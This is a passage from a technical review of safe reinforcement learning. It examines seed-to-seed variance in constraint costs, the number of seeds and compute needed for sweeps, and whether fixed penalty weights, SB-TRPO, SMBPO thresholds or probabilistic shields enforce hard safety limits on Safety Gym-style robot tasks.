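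|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.500 | 0.500 to 0.556 |
| 1 | 23.4 | 0.517 | 0.517 to 0.556 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 0.537 | 0.537 to 0.556 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.558 | none |
| 5 | 16.8 | 0.610 | none |

At a standard deviation of 5, the designer has to accept a return of 20.5, which is 82% of the best.

Variation between seeds weakens the protection that a corner in the frontier gives against a poorly chosen weight. In the four-policy example, every weight between 0.086 and 0.8 selects the policy with a cost of exactly 25, which is the limit. If costs vary symmetrically around 25 across seeds, half of the runs exceed the limit. The next safer policy earns half as much reward.

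The measured results on Goal lead to the same conclusion. With a standard deviation of 1.82, the average cost has to be about 22 for 95% of runs to comply. Interpolating between the two retrained weights gives that cost at λ ≈ 2.8, where the return is about 15% lower than at λ*. Weights above about 2.6 lose more than 10% of the return, so no weight both keeps the loss within 10% and makes 95% of runs comply. With gradient ascent, the designer could lower the limit in the training code to about 23.6 and lose roughly 6% of the return. The fixed weight loses more return because its cost varies more between seeds, and it also requires a new search. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

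These calculations treat the standard deviation as known, but a designer has to estimate it from a few runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate where a given share of future runs will fall. Suppose costs are normally distributed and the measured standard deviation is 5. To be 95% confident that 95% of runs will comply with a limit of 25, the designer needs a measured mean cost of at most 10.4 with ten seeds and 4.0 with five. With three seeds, no mean cost is low enough. Without assuming a normal distribution, the designer would need 59 runs, all compliant, for the same confidence.

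Running more seeds makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Patterson and colleagues stress that the width of a confidence interval around the mean shrinks towards zero as runs are added, while the standard deviation approaches its true value.

A designer who trains in a simulator can also train several policies, test each one and keep one that passes. If each run independently has a 42% chance of failing, at least one of three will pass 93% of the time, and at least one of five 99% of the time. The tests need many episodes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a good example by testing the policy from each of ten seeds for 1,000 episodes and reporting the safety rate of the worst seed as well as the average.

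### How many seeds a comparison needs

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly averages in CRAX become reliable as seeds are added. They trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on each of the eight level 1 tasks. They computed the 95% confidence interval around the average final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of that average. Averaged over methods, tasks, reward and cost, the half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that.

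Part of this fall comes from how the interval is calculated. The usual interval is a multiplier times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of runs, and the multiplier is larger for small samples. According to Patterson and colleagues, it is 4.3 for three runs and 2.3 for ten.

The average combines tasks with very different half-widths. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Goal and Circle but about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with twenty seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. Doubling the seeds would have narrowed the interval by about a third if the spread had stayed the same, so the later runs probably included failures that were rare among the earlier ones.

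Results from a few seeds can also look more certain than they are. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Patterson and colleagues show how easily this happens. In their example, DQN, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, failed badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task, so a set of ten runs contained no failures about 60% of the time. In that example, 20 runs were enough for reliable intervals. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, examined intervals computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs and concluded that comparisons need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment.

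The sweeps described in earlier sections mostly used three or five seeds. At a typical half-width of 40%, a measured cost of 25 is compatible with a true average from 15 to 35, and at 22% the range is about 19.5 to 30.5. CRAX's results show gaps of this size. PPO-Lagrangian with standard settings had an average cost of 25.2 on Push in the three-seed sweep and 17.6 in the ten-seed comparison. Its return on Reach was 56.8 in the sweep and 100.2 in the comparison. Most of the differences between neighboring settings in those sweeps are no larger than these gaps, though differences between the two batches of code may have contributed to them.

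Variation between seeds matters most near the cost limit. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5, a penalty weight with a true average cost of 26 will appear to meet a limit of 25 about 36% of the time with three seeds and 26% of the time with ten. Reducing that error rate to 5% takes 68 seeds. The claim that a multiplier's settings hardly matter on Goal is safer, since CRAX's runs on that task barely differ between seeds.

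Choosing the best weight from a sweep biases its measured cost downward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tried six fixed penalties from 0.1 to 1.0 and selected the one with the fewest violations. If six weights had the same true average cost, with a standard deviation of 5 across seeds and three seeds each, the lowest of the six measured averages would be about 3.7 units below the true one on average, by chance alone. A weight that truly averaged 27 would then appear to meet a limit of 25. Running the chosen weight again with new seeds removes the bias.

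*OSIL* (2026), which learns safe policies from recorded behavior, compares an adaptive penalty coefficient with five fixed ones from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a Circle task. With five seeds, the adaptive coefficient gave consistently lower cost. But neighboring fixed values differ by up to a factor of 10. These gaps limit the evidence in the same way as the small grids described earlier, and using five seeds does not make up for them.

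### The cost of a proper sweep

The Spoor experiments took about 57,000 processor core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. About four fifths of the runs were for the sweep of fixed weights. Testing each of the 25 weights with 59 seeds would take about 34,000 core-hours per task.

Splitting the work into two stages takes much less compute. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing settings in one experiment and measuring their performance in a second. Running three seeds at each of 25 weights, then 59 new seeds at the most promising weight, takes 134 runs, or about 3,100 core-hours, roughly half of what the Spoor sweep used per task. However, if some of the 59 runs exceed the limit, the designer has to choose a higher weight and repeat the second stage.

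Faster simulation makes even the full version practical. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX reached about 340,000 on a humanoid task and about a million on two others. They estimate that their main experiments, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

A 500-million-step PPO run on Reach took 13 minutes. At that speed, a sweep of 25 weights with ten seeds each would take a little over two days on one processor, and 59 confirmation runs would take 13 hours. Tasks with more complex bodies would take longer. The hyperparameter sweeps in CRAX never vary PPOCost's weight, so nobody has yet used this speed to measure how much results with a fixed weight vary from run to run.

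## Whether any weight acts as a hard constraint

The cost limit discussed so far applies to an average. A designer whose robot works near people may want a stricter guarantee, which a large weight does not necessarily provide.

### Three meanings of a limit

A cost limit of 25 can mean three different things:

- **Average limit:** the average cost per episode is at most 25.
- **Per-episode limit:** every single episode has a cost of at most 25.
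- **Zero-violation rule:** no episode contains any unsafe step, which is the same as a limit of 0 in every episode.

A limit on average cost guarantees little about the other two meanings. Because costs are never negative, the share of episodes with a cost of k or more is at most the average cost divided by k. With an average of 25, up to a quarter of episodes can contain 100 or more unsafe steps, or every episode can contain at least one. The three meanings converge only as the average approaches zero. An average of 0.02 means at most 2% of episodes contain an unsafe step, and an average of 0 means none do.

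Safety Gym and its successors score a method by its average episode cost, so they test only whether it meets the limit on average. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), in *Safety-Biased Policy Optimisation*, also measured the share of episodes without any unsafe step, and a method can do well on one score and poorly on the other. On a level 2 Circle task with the Car robot, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier had an average cost of 27, but 89% of its episodes were safe. On the Hopper velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 2.9, but 58% of its episodes were safe. The Car agent's unsafe episodes averaged about 245 unsafe steps, while the Hopper agent broke the speed limit for about seven steps in each of its unsafe episodes.

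They also trained some methods twice, once with an average limit of 0 and once with a limit of 15. The table gives the share of completely safe episodes.

| Task | CPO, limit 0 | CPO, limit 15 | TRPO-Lagrangian, limit 0 | TRPO-Lagrangian, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 54% | 81% | 44% |
| Point Push | 77% | 61% | 78% | 64% |
| Point Goal | 86% | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Swimmer velocity | 99% | 0.1% | 33% | 0% |

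On Swimmer, almost no episode was safe even with a cost limit of 15, which is stricter than the conventional 25. This makes sense because the robot earns reward for speed, so it does best by swimming close to the speed limit and slips over it for a few steps in nearly every episode. In the navigation tasks, the unsafe steps are concentrated in fewer episodes, so more episodes are safe at the same average cost.

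A fixed weight also suits a per-episode limit poorly because it applies the same penalty λ to the first unsafe step in an episode as to the 26th, although only the 26th breaks the limit. To respect a per-episode limit, an agent has to know how much cost it has already accumulated. Some methods add this running total to the agent's input, but the usual fixed-weight, Lagrangian and hinge methods do not.

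### What a very large weight does

In principle, whether a finite weight can bring the cost to zero depends on how steeply the best achievable return rises as cost increases from zero. Suppose the best zero-cost policy has a return of 20 and each unit of cost adds at most 0.5 to the return. With any weight above 0.5, that policy is optimal, just as it would be under a hard constraint of zero cost.

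On the smooth curve used earlier, F(c) = 5√c, the slope grows without bound as the cost approaches zero, so no finite weight reduces the cost to zero. Even a weight of 100 leaves a cost of 0.0006, and it lowers the return to 0.125.

In the sweeps by Spoor and colleagues, cost and return both fall, with small exceptions, as the weight rises towards 10, the highest value they tried. On Circle, the plotted return stays well above zero across the whole range, so the robot still does its task under a heavy penalty. On Button, the robot stopped pressing buttons at a weight of 7.95, but its average cost still did not fall below 10.

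The collapsed runs on the Ant velocity task failed differently, with a weight of only 1.28. Their average return was −2,602, so some of the robots were probably moving backwards or thrashing. A motionless ant would have ended with a positive return, because the standard Ant task gives a constant bonus for every step the robot stays upright.

The gradient scaling in these experiments may be the cause. The average cost was 0.52, so a batch of 20,000 steps contains about ten unsafe steps, and the estimated cost gradient is probably mostly noise. The program scales this estimate up to the length of the reward gradient and gives it 56% of the total weight. A learned multiplier avoids this because it shrinks once the cost is under the limit. Under the printed gradient-ascent rule, a multiplier of 1.28 would reach zero within two rounds at an average cost of 0.52.

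Doing nothing is the more common failure, and even a small weight can push an agent towards it. For example, a hypothetical robot that has just started training might have a return of 0.5 and a cost of 50. It scores worse than standing still at any weight above 0.01. The corner-cutting policy from the first section, with a return of 24 and a cost of 25, scores better than standing still at any weight below 0.96. Between those two weights, the robot could eventually score better by learning a useful policy, but PPO improves a policy in small steps, and the first steps lead towards standing still. A larger weight makes that pull stronger.

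### Training with a limit of zero

Kanwar and colleagues argue that when a single unsafe event would be a catastrophe, the limit should be zero. They say that a positive limit confuses the problem specification with a tuning parameter. In their experience, the amount of violation that lets learning progress is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks.

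When the cost limit is zero, the excess over the limit is J_C itself, which is never negative, so gradient ascent in a Lagrangian method can raise the multiplier but never lower it. The agent may stay unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts small, and a multiplier that grows too large stays that way. A PID rule partly avoids this because its proportional term falls when the cost falls, but its running total of past excesses cannot shrink.

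A limit of zero also changes the hinge penalty. Because cost is never negative, κ·max(0, J_C − 0) equals κ·J_C, so P3O's objective is the same as that of a fixed weight. P3O tolerates a large κ at positive limits because the penalty stops at the limit, and it loses that property here. Its runs in this comparison, with κ listed as 10, are therefore close to a test of a large fixed weight, although the hinge in P3O's update can still switch off briefly when the cost is low.

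CPO, by contrast, takes steps that reduce cost without regard to reward when no policy near the current one has zero cost, so the agent often ends up somewhere safe but useless, such as a corner without hazards. To learn a way out, the agent would have to touch a hazard now and then, but CPO does not allow a step that raises the expected cost above zero.

The new method, SB-TRPO, requires only some progress on cost at each update. It computes two steps of limited size, one that would raise reward the most and one that would lower cost the most, and mixes them so that the predicted fall in cost is at least a fraction β of the largest possible fall. Suppose the cost step would lower the cost by 2, the reward step would raise it by 1, and β is 0.75. The mixture has to lower the cost by 1.5, so the cost step gets five sixths of the weight and the reward step one sixth. If the reward step already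 lowered the cost by 1.5 or more, it would get all the weight. With β = 1, the method reduces to CPO.

SB-TRPO therefore still weighs cost against reward, at 5 to 1 in this example, but it computes a new weight from the two gradients at every update. The designer picks β, which does not depend on the scale of the rewards or the costs.

Kanwar and colleagues trained it and eleven other methods on eight tasks, with five seeds and 20 million steps each. The six navigation tasks were at level 2, which has the most hazards. Each cell gives the return, the average cost (in brackets) and the share of completely safe episodes.

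| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | CPO | P3O | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | −0.47 (27), 59% | −3.4 (13), 77% | −1.6 (5.8), 77% | 0.3 (15), about 70% | 0.53 (9.2), 73% |
| Point Button | 3.2 (76), 18% | −1.8 (24), 61% | −3.2 (5.8), 76% | −0.01 (23) | 1.9 (15), 47% |
| Point Goal | 2.8 (42), 47% | −2.3 (17), 78% | −1.5 (9.3), 86% | 0.05 (36) | 1.5 (16), 72% |
| Car Push | −0.20 (34), 65% | −0.99 (34), 69% | −1.4 (4.2), 93% | 0.38 (28), about 70% | 0.55 (16), 71% |
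| Car Circle | 8.7 (22), 86% | 1.3 (27), 89% | 0.96 (0.98), 99% | 7.6 (11), about 85% | 7.8 (0.72), 99% |
| Car Goal | 2.6 (54), 45% | −0.79 (23), 73% | −0.89 (13), 82% | 0.73 (40), about 55% | 1.1 (16), 74% |
| Hopper velocity | 890 (2.9), 58% | 1,000 (0.08), 81% | 880 (0), 100% | 1,700 (8.9), about 45% | 900 (0.006), 99% |
| Swimmer velocity | 40 (6.5), 57% | 0.7 (0.04), 88% | −3.8 (0.02), 99% | 110 (0.22), about 90% | 49 (0.87), 98% |

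The safe shares for P3O are estimates from a combined score that the paper reports, which is the safe share times the return in safe episodes, divided by the cost plus 1. The estimates assume that P3O's return in safe episodes matches its overall return, and on two tasks that return is too close to zero to divide by.

No method in the table came close to meeting the zero-violation rule on the Push, Button and Goal tasks. CPO did best, with 76% to 93% of episodes safe, but its return was negative on all five tasks. Recorded videos of its Car Goal policy show the robot avoiding the area containing the goals and hazards, yet some episodes were still unsafe.

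P3O's near-fixed weight of 10 left average costs of 15 to 40 on those five tasks, with returns close to zero on all of them. A larger weight would therefore have had almost no return left to trade for safety. On Hopper and Swimmer, where a safe and useful policy is apparently easy to find, the same weight gave the highest return of any method, with costs of 8.9 and 0.22 respectively.

SB-TRPO earned a positive return on every task and beat P3O on both return and cost on all six navigation tasks. But it is not a hard constraint either, since between 26% and 53% of its episodes on the Push, Button and Goal tasks contained an unsafe step. The paper says the method does not guarantee safety on the hardest benchmarks. P3O did better on both return and cost on Swimmer, an exception to the paper's claim that no other algorithm achieves a lower cost without a lower return.

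The comparison also somewhat favours SB-TRPO, because Kanwar and colleagues searched β between 0.6 and 0.9 before settling on 0.75, while the other methods used SafePO's default settings with only the limit changed to 0. Within that range, changing β traded return against cost almost linearly. Adding a critic, which SB-TRPO normally lacks, had just as large an effect. On Car Goal, it cut the share of safe episodes from 66% to 40% at the same β and raised the return in safe episodes about fourfold. So β is easier to choose than λ, but it does not by itself determine how safe the policy will be.

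If each unsafe step costs 1, the share of unsafe episodes cannot exceed the average cost. The PID method on Hopper had an average cost of 0.08, but 19% of its episodes were unsafe, so the two figures probably cover different sets of episodes.

### When a finite penalty is enough

In some settings, a large enough penalty provably rules out unsafe behavior, and the designer can calculate the required size in advance. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give such a threshold in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Their standard example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time. They call such a state irrecoverable. A safe agent has to avoid irrecoverable states as well as collisions.

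Their argument needs three assumptions. The world is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result. An unsafe state is permanent, so the agent receives −C at every step from then on, whatever it does. Finally, from any irrecoverable state, the agent reaches an unsafe one within H steps.

Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and let γ be the discount factor. The proof compares the highest return possible after an unsafe action with the lowest return possible after a safe one.

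- After an unsafe action, the agent can collect at most r_max for H steps and then receives −C forever. The discounted total is at most [r_max·(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H] / (1 − γ).
- After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, and it receives at least r_min at every step. The total is at least r_min / (1 − γ).

The safe action is always better if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which gives

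C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The table below lists the thresholds for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Its last column gives the equivalent one-time penalty at the moment of failure, C/(1 − γ).

| Steps to failure, H | Smallest C | As a single charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

For failures that follow within ten steps, the penalty needed is modest, because the agent already loses all its future reward after an unsafe event. If rewards are always comfortably positive, ending the episode can be enough by itself. With rewards between 0.5 and 1 and H = 10, the formula gives a negative threshold, so C = 0 works. Thomas and colleagues removed the constant "alive bonus" from the standard walking tasks before testing safety, because the bonus discourages falling even without a penalty.

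As with the hinge penalty, any C above the threshold works. This threshold is easier to use because it depends on the range of rewards, the discount factor and H, which a designer may know before training, whereas the hinge threshold depends on an unknown multiplier. Multiplying the rewards by ten still multiplies this threshold by ten.

Thomas and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm called SMBPO. It learns a model of the robot's dynamics, simulates ten steps ahead from states it has visited, and trains on both the real and simulated experience. It recomputes the penalty C from the formula as it observes more rewards, so C needs no manual tuning. They tested SMBPO with five seeds on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid). Episodes ended at a violation, which meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head.

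SMBPO earned as much reward as the model-free safe methods or more, with a fraction of their violations. It did not eliminate violations, because the learned model is inaccurate at first and the agent has to fall before the model can learn to predict falls. The version of the theorem that allows for an imperfect model also requires the agent to plan for the worst outcome possible under the model. In the experiments this was too cautious and hurt exploration, so the working algorithm averages over the model's predictions instead, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

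Larger hand-set values of C led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning. The theorem predicts no such trade-off once C is past the threshold, because it describes the best policy for a given C, not the time a learner needs to reach it.

Thomas and colleagues tuned the penalty setting of one baseline, a Lagrangian method, by trying 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The best value was 1,000 for the hopper and the cheetah but 1 for the ant and the humanoid. A formula that avoids this search is useful even if it comes with no guarantee in practice.

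### What randomness does to the threshold

The deterministic assumption matters. An appendix to the same paper sketches an extension to random dynamics, but the experiments do not test it. In this extension, an action is acceptable if the agent can keep its chance of failure below p after taking it. An unacceptable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. To separate the two, the penalty C must exceed a bound whose denominator is q·γ^H − p.

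That denominator has to be positive, so unacceptable actions must be clearly more likely to fail soon than acceptable ones are to fail ever. According to the appendix, q can never be larger than p. If that were true, the denominator would always be negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no penalty would be large enough to meet the condition. The bound works only when actions fall into two well-separated groups. Suppose every action has either less than a 1% chance of ever leading to failure or at least a 50% chance of leading to failure within ten steps. The formulas then give C > 1.24, about twelve times the deterministic value for the same H.

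If even good actions carry some risk, a larger penalty lowers their value too, so it can't single out the bad ones. An enormous penalty makes the agent minimize risk regardless of reward, whereas a 1% limit would let it maximize reward while keeping the risk within 1%.

### Why the Safety Gym tasks are different

In Safety Gym, a robot that drives into a hazard incurs a cost of 1 per step, but it can drive out and continue collecting reward as before. In the theory above, an unsafe event ends the episode, and the loss of future reward provides much of the deterrence that would otherwise have to come from the penalty.

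In theory, a finite weight can still act as a hard constraint, at least if the dynamics are deterministic and the robot can always avoid the next hazard. On PointGoal1, unconstrained PPO had a return of about 25 per episode. If no policy can gain more than about 30 in an episode by entering a hazard, a weight of 30 on the raw cost makes the penalty for a single unsafe step larger than any gain from it, so the best policy for that weight never enters a hazard.

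But the weight is useless for training. An untrained agent that spends 50 steps in hazards would score about −1,500, and reaching a goal along the way would barely change that. Standing still would score 0. Achiam and co-workers found that a robot learned nothing at a weight of 5, though on a different task.

Sparse costs and random actions also keep the cost above zero. Kanwar and colleagues point out that the cost signal is sparse, because a robot that passes a centimeter from a hazard gets the same cost of 0 as one that stays a meter away. The agent learns about hazards only by entering them, so it gets less information as it becomes safer. The policies in their study also sample actions from a normal distribution whose width is the same in every state. A robot near a hazard therefore has some chance of steering into it unless it keeps a wide margin or the noise shrinks during training.

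Spoor and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as "not strict constraint enforcers by design". The same is true of fixed weights, and there is no sign that raising the weight would change this on the harder navigation tasks.

### Blocking unsafe actions instead

Another approach, called shielding, leaves the reward unchanged and blocks the agent from taking dangerous actions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that enforces a limit p on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It applies to problems with a finite number of states and requires advance knowledge of how the dangerous parts of the environment work.

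For every state, the program first computes the smallest possible probability of ending up in an unsafe state from there, rounded up slightly to be cautious. The agent starts with a risk budget of p. With each move, it also chooses the budget it will have in each state the move could lead to. The average of these budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, cannot exceed the current budget, and no state's budget can be smaller than its minimum risk.

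For example, suppose the risk budget is 5% and a move leads to a dangerous state 10% of the time and to a safe one otherwise. If the minimum risk from the dangerous state is 30%, the move carries a 3% risk, so the shield allows it. If the move led to the dangerous state 20% of the time, its risk would be 6%, and the shield would not let the agent make it every time. The agent could still make the move with a probability of five sixths and a riskless one otherwise, because the average risk would then be 5%.

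Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy whose choice depends only on the current state and budget meets the limit, however badly it has been trained, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training. They also prove that the shield excludes no optimal policy if the minimum risks are exact. PPO learns inside the shield with no cost term and no λ.

They compared this with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, using OmniSafe's code, on small problems with very tight limits.

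| Problem | States | Limit on the probability of failure | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, two versions | 81 and 900 | 5% | 25,000 and 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 each | 1% | 200,000 |
| Pacman | about 100,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

In the bridge problems, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and must not fall into lava. Each move goes in a random wrong direction 4% of the time, so a single step beside one lava square carries a 1.3% chance of falling in, which is over the 1% limit. The direct route is therefore too risky, and the agent has to learn a longer one.

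The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every problem, and its return was at or near the maximum of 1 on both bridge problems and both colour bomb problems. It learned a little more slowly than plain PPO in general, and much more slowly on the bridge problems, where plain PPO takes the direct route. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety requirement, but their returns were much lower than the shielded agent's on every problem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these methods converge slowly when the limit is very tight.

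In these problems, an agent can fail at most once per episode, so its average cost equals its probability of failure, and an average limit of 0.01 is a 1% limit on risk. This risk is hard to measure from one batch. If a batch contains 20,000 steps and episodes last 600, each batch has about 33 episodes. An agent exactly at the limit would have no failures in 72% of batches and an apparent risk of at least 3% in the rest. PPO-Lagrangian has to adjust its multiplier using these noisy estimates. The longest run was also only a twentieth of the usual 10 million steps, which gave the multiplier little time to settle, so the comparison probably understates how well PPO-Lagrangian could do with more training.

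The shield's guarantee depends on a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which Safety Gym agents do not have. Pacman had about 100,000 states even after the researchers left the coins out of the safety calculation, and no such list exists for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings. If a designer has to estimate the probabilities by trial and error, failures can happen before the shield is in place.
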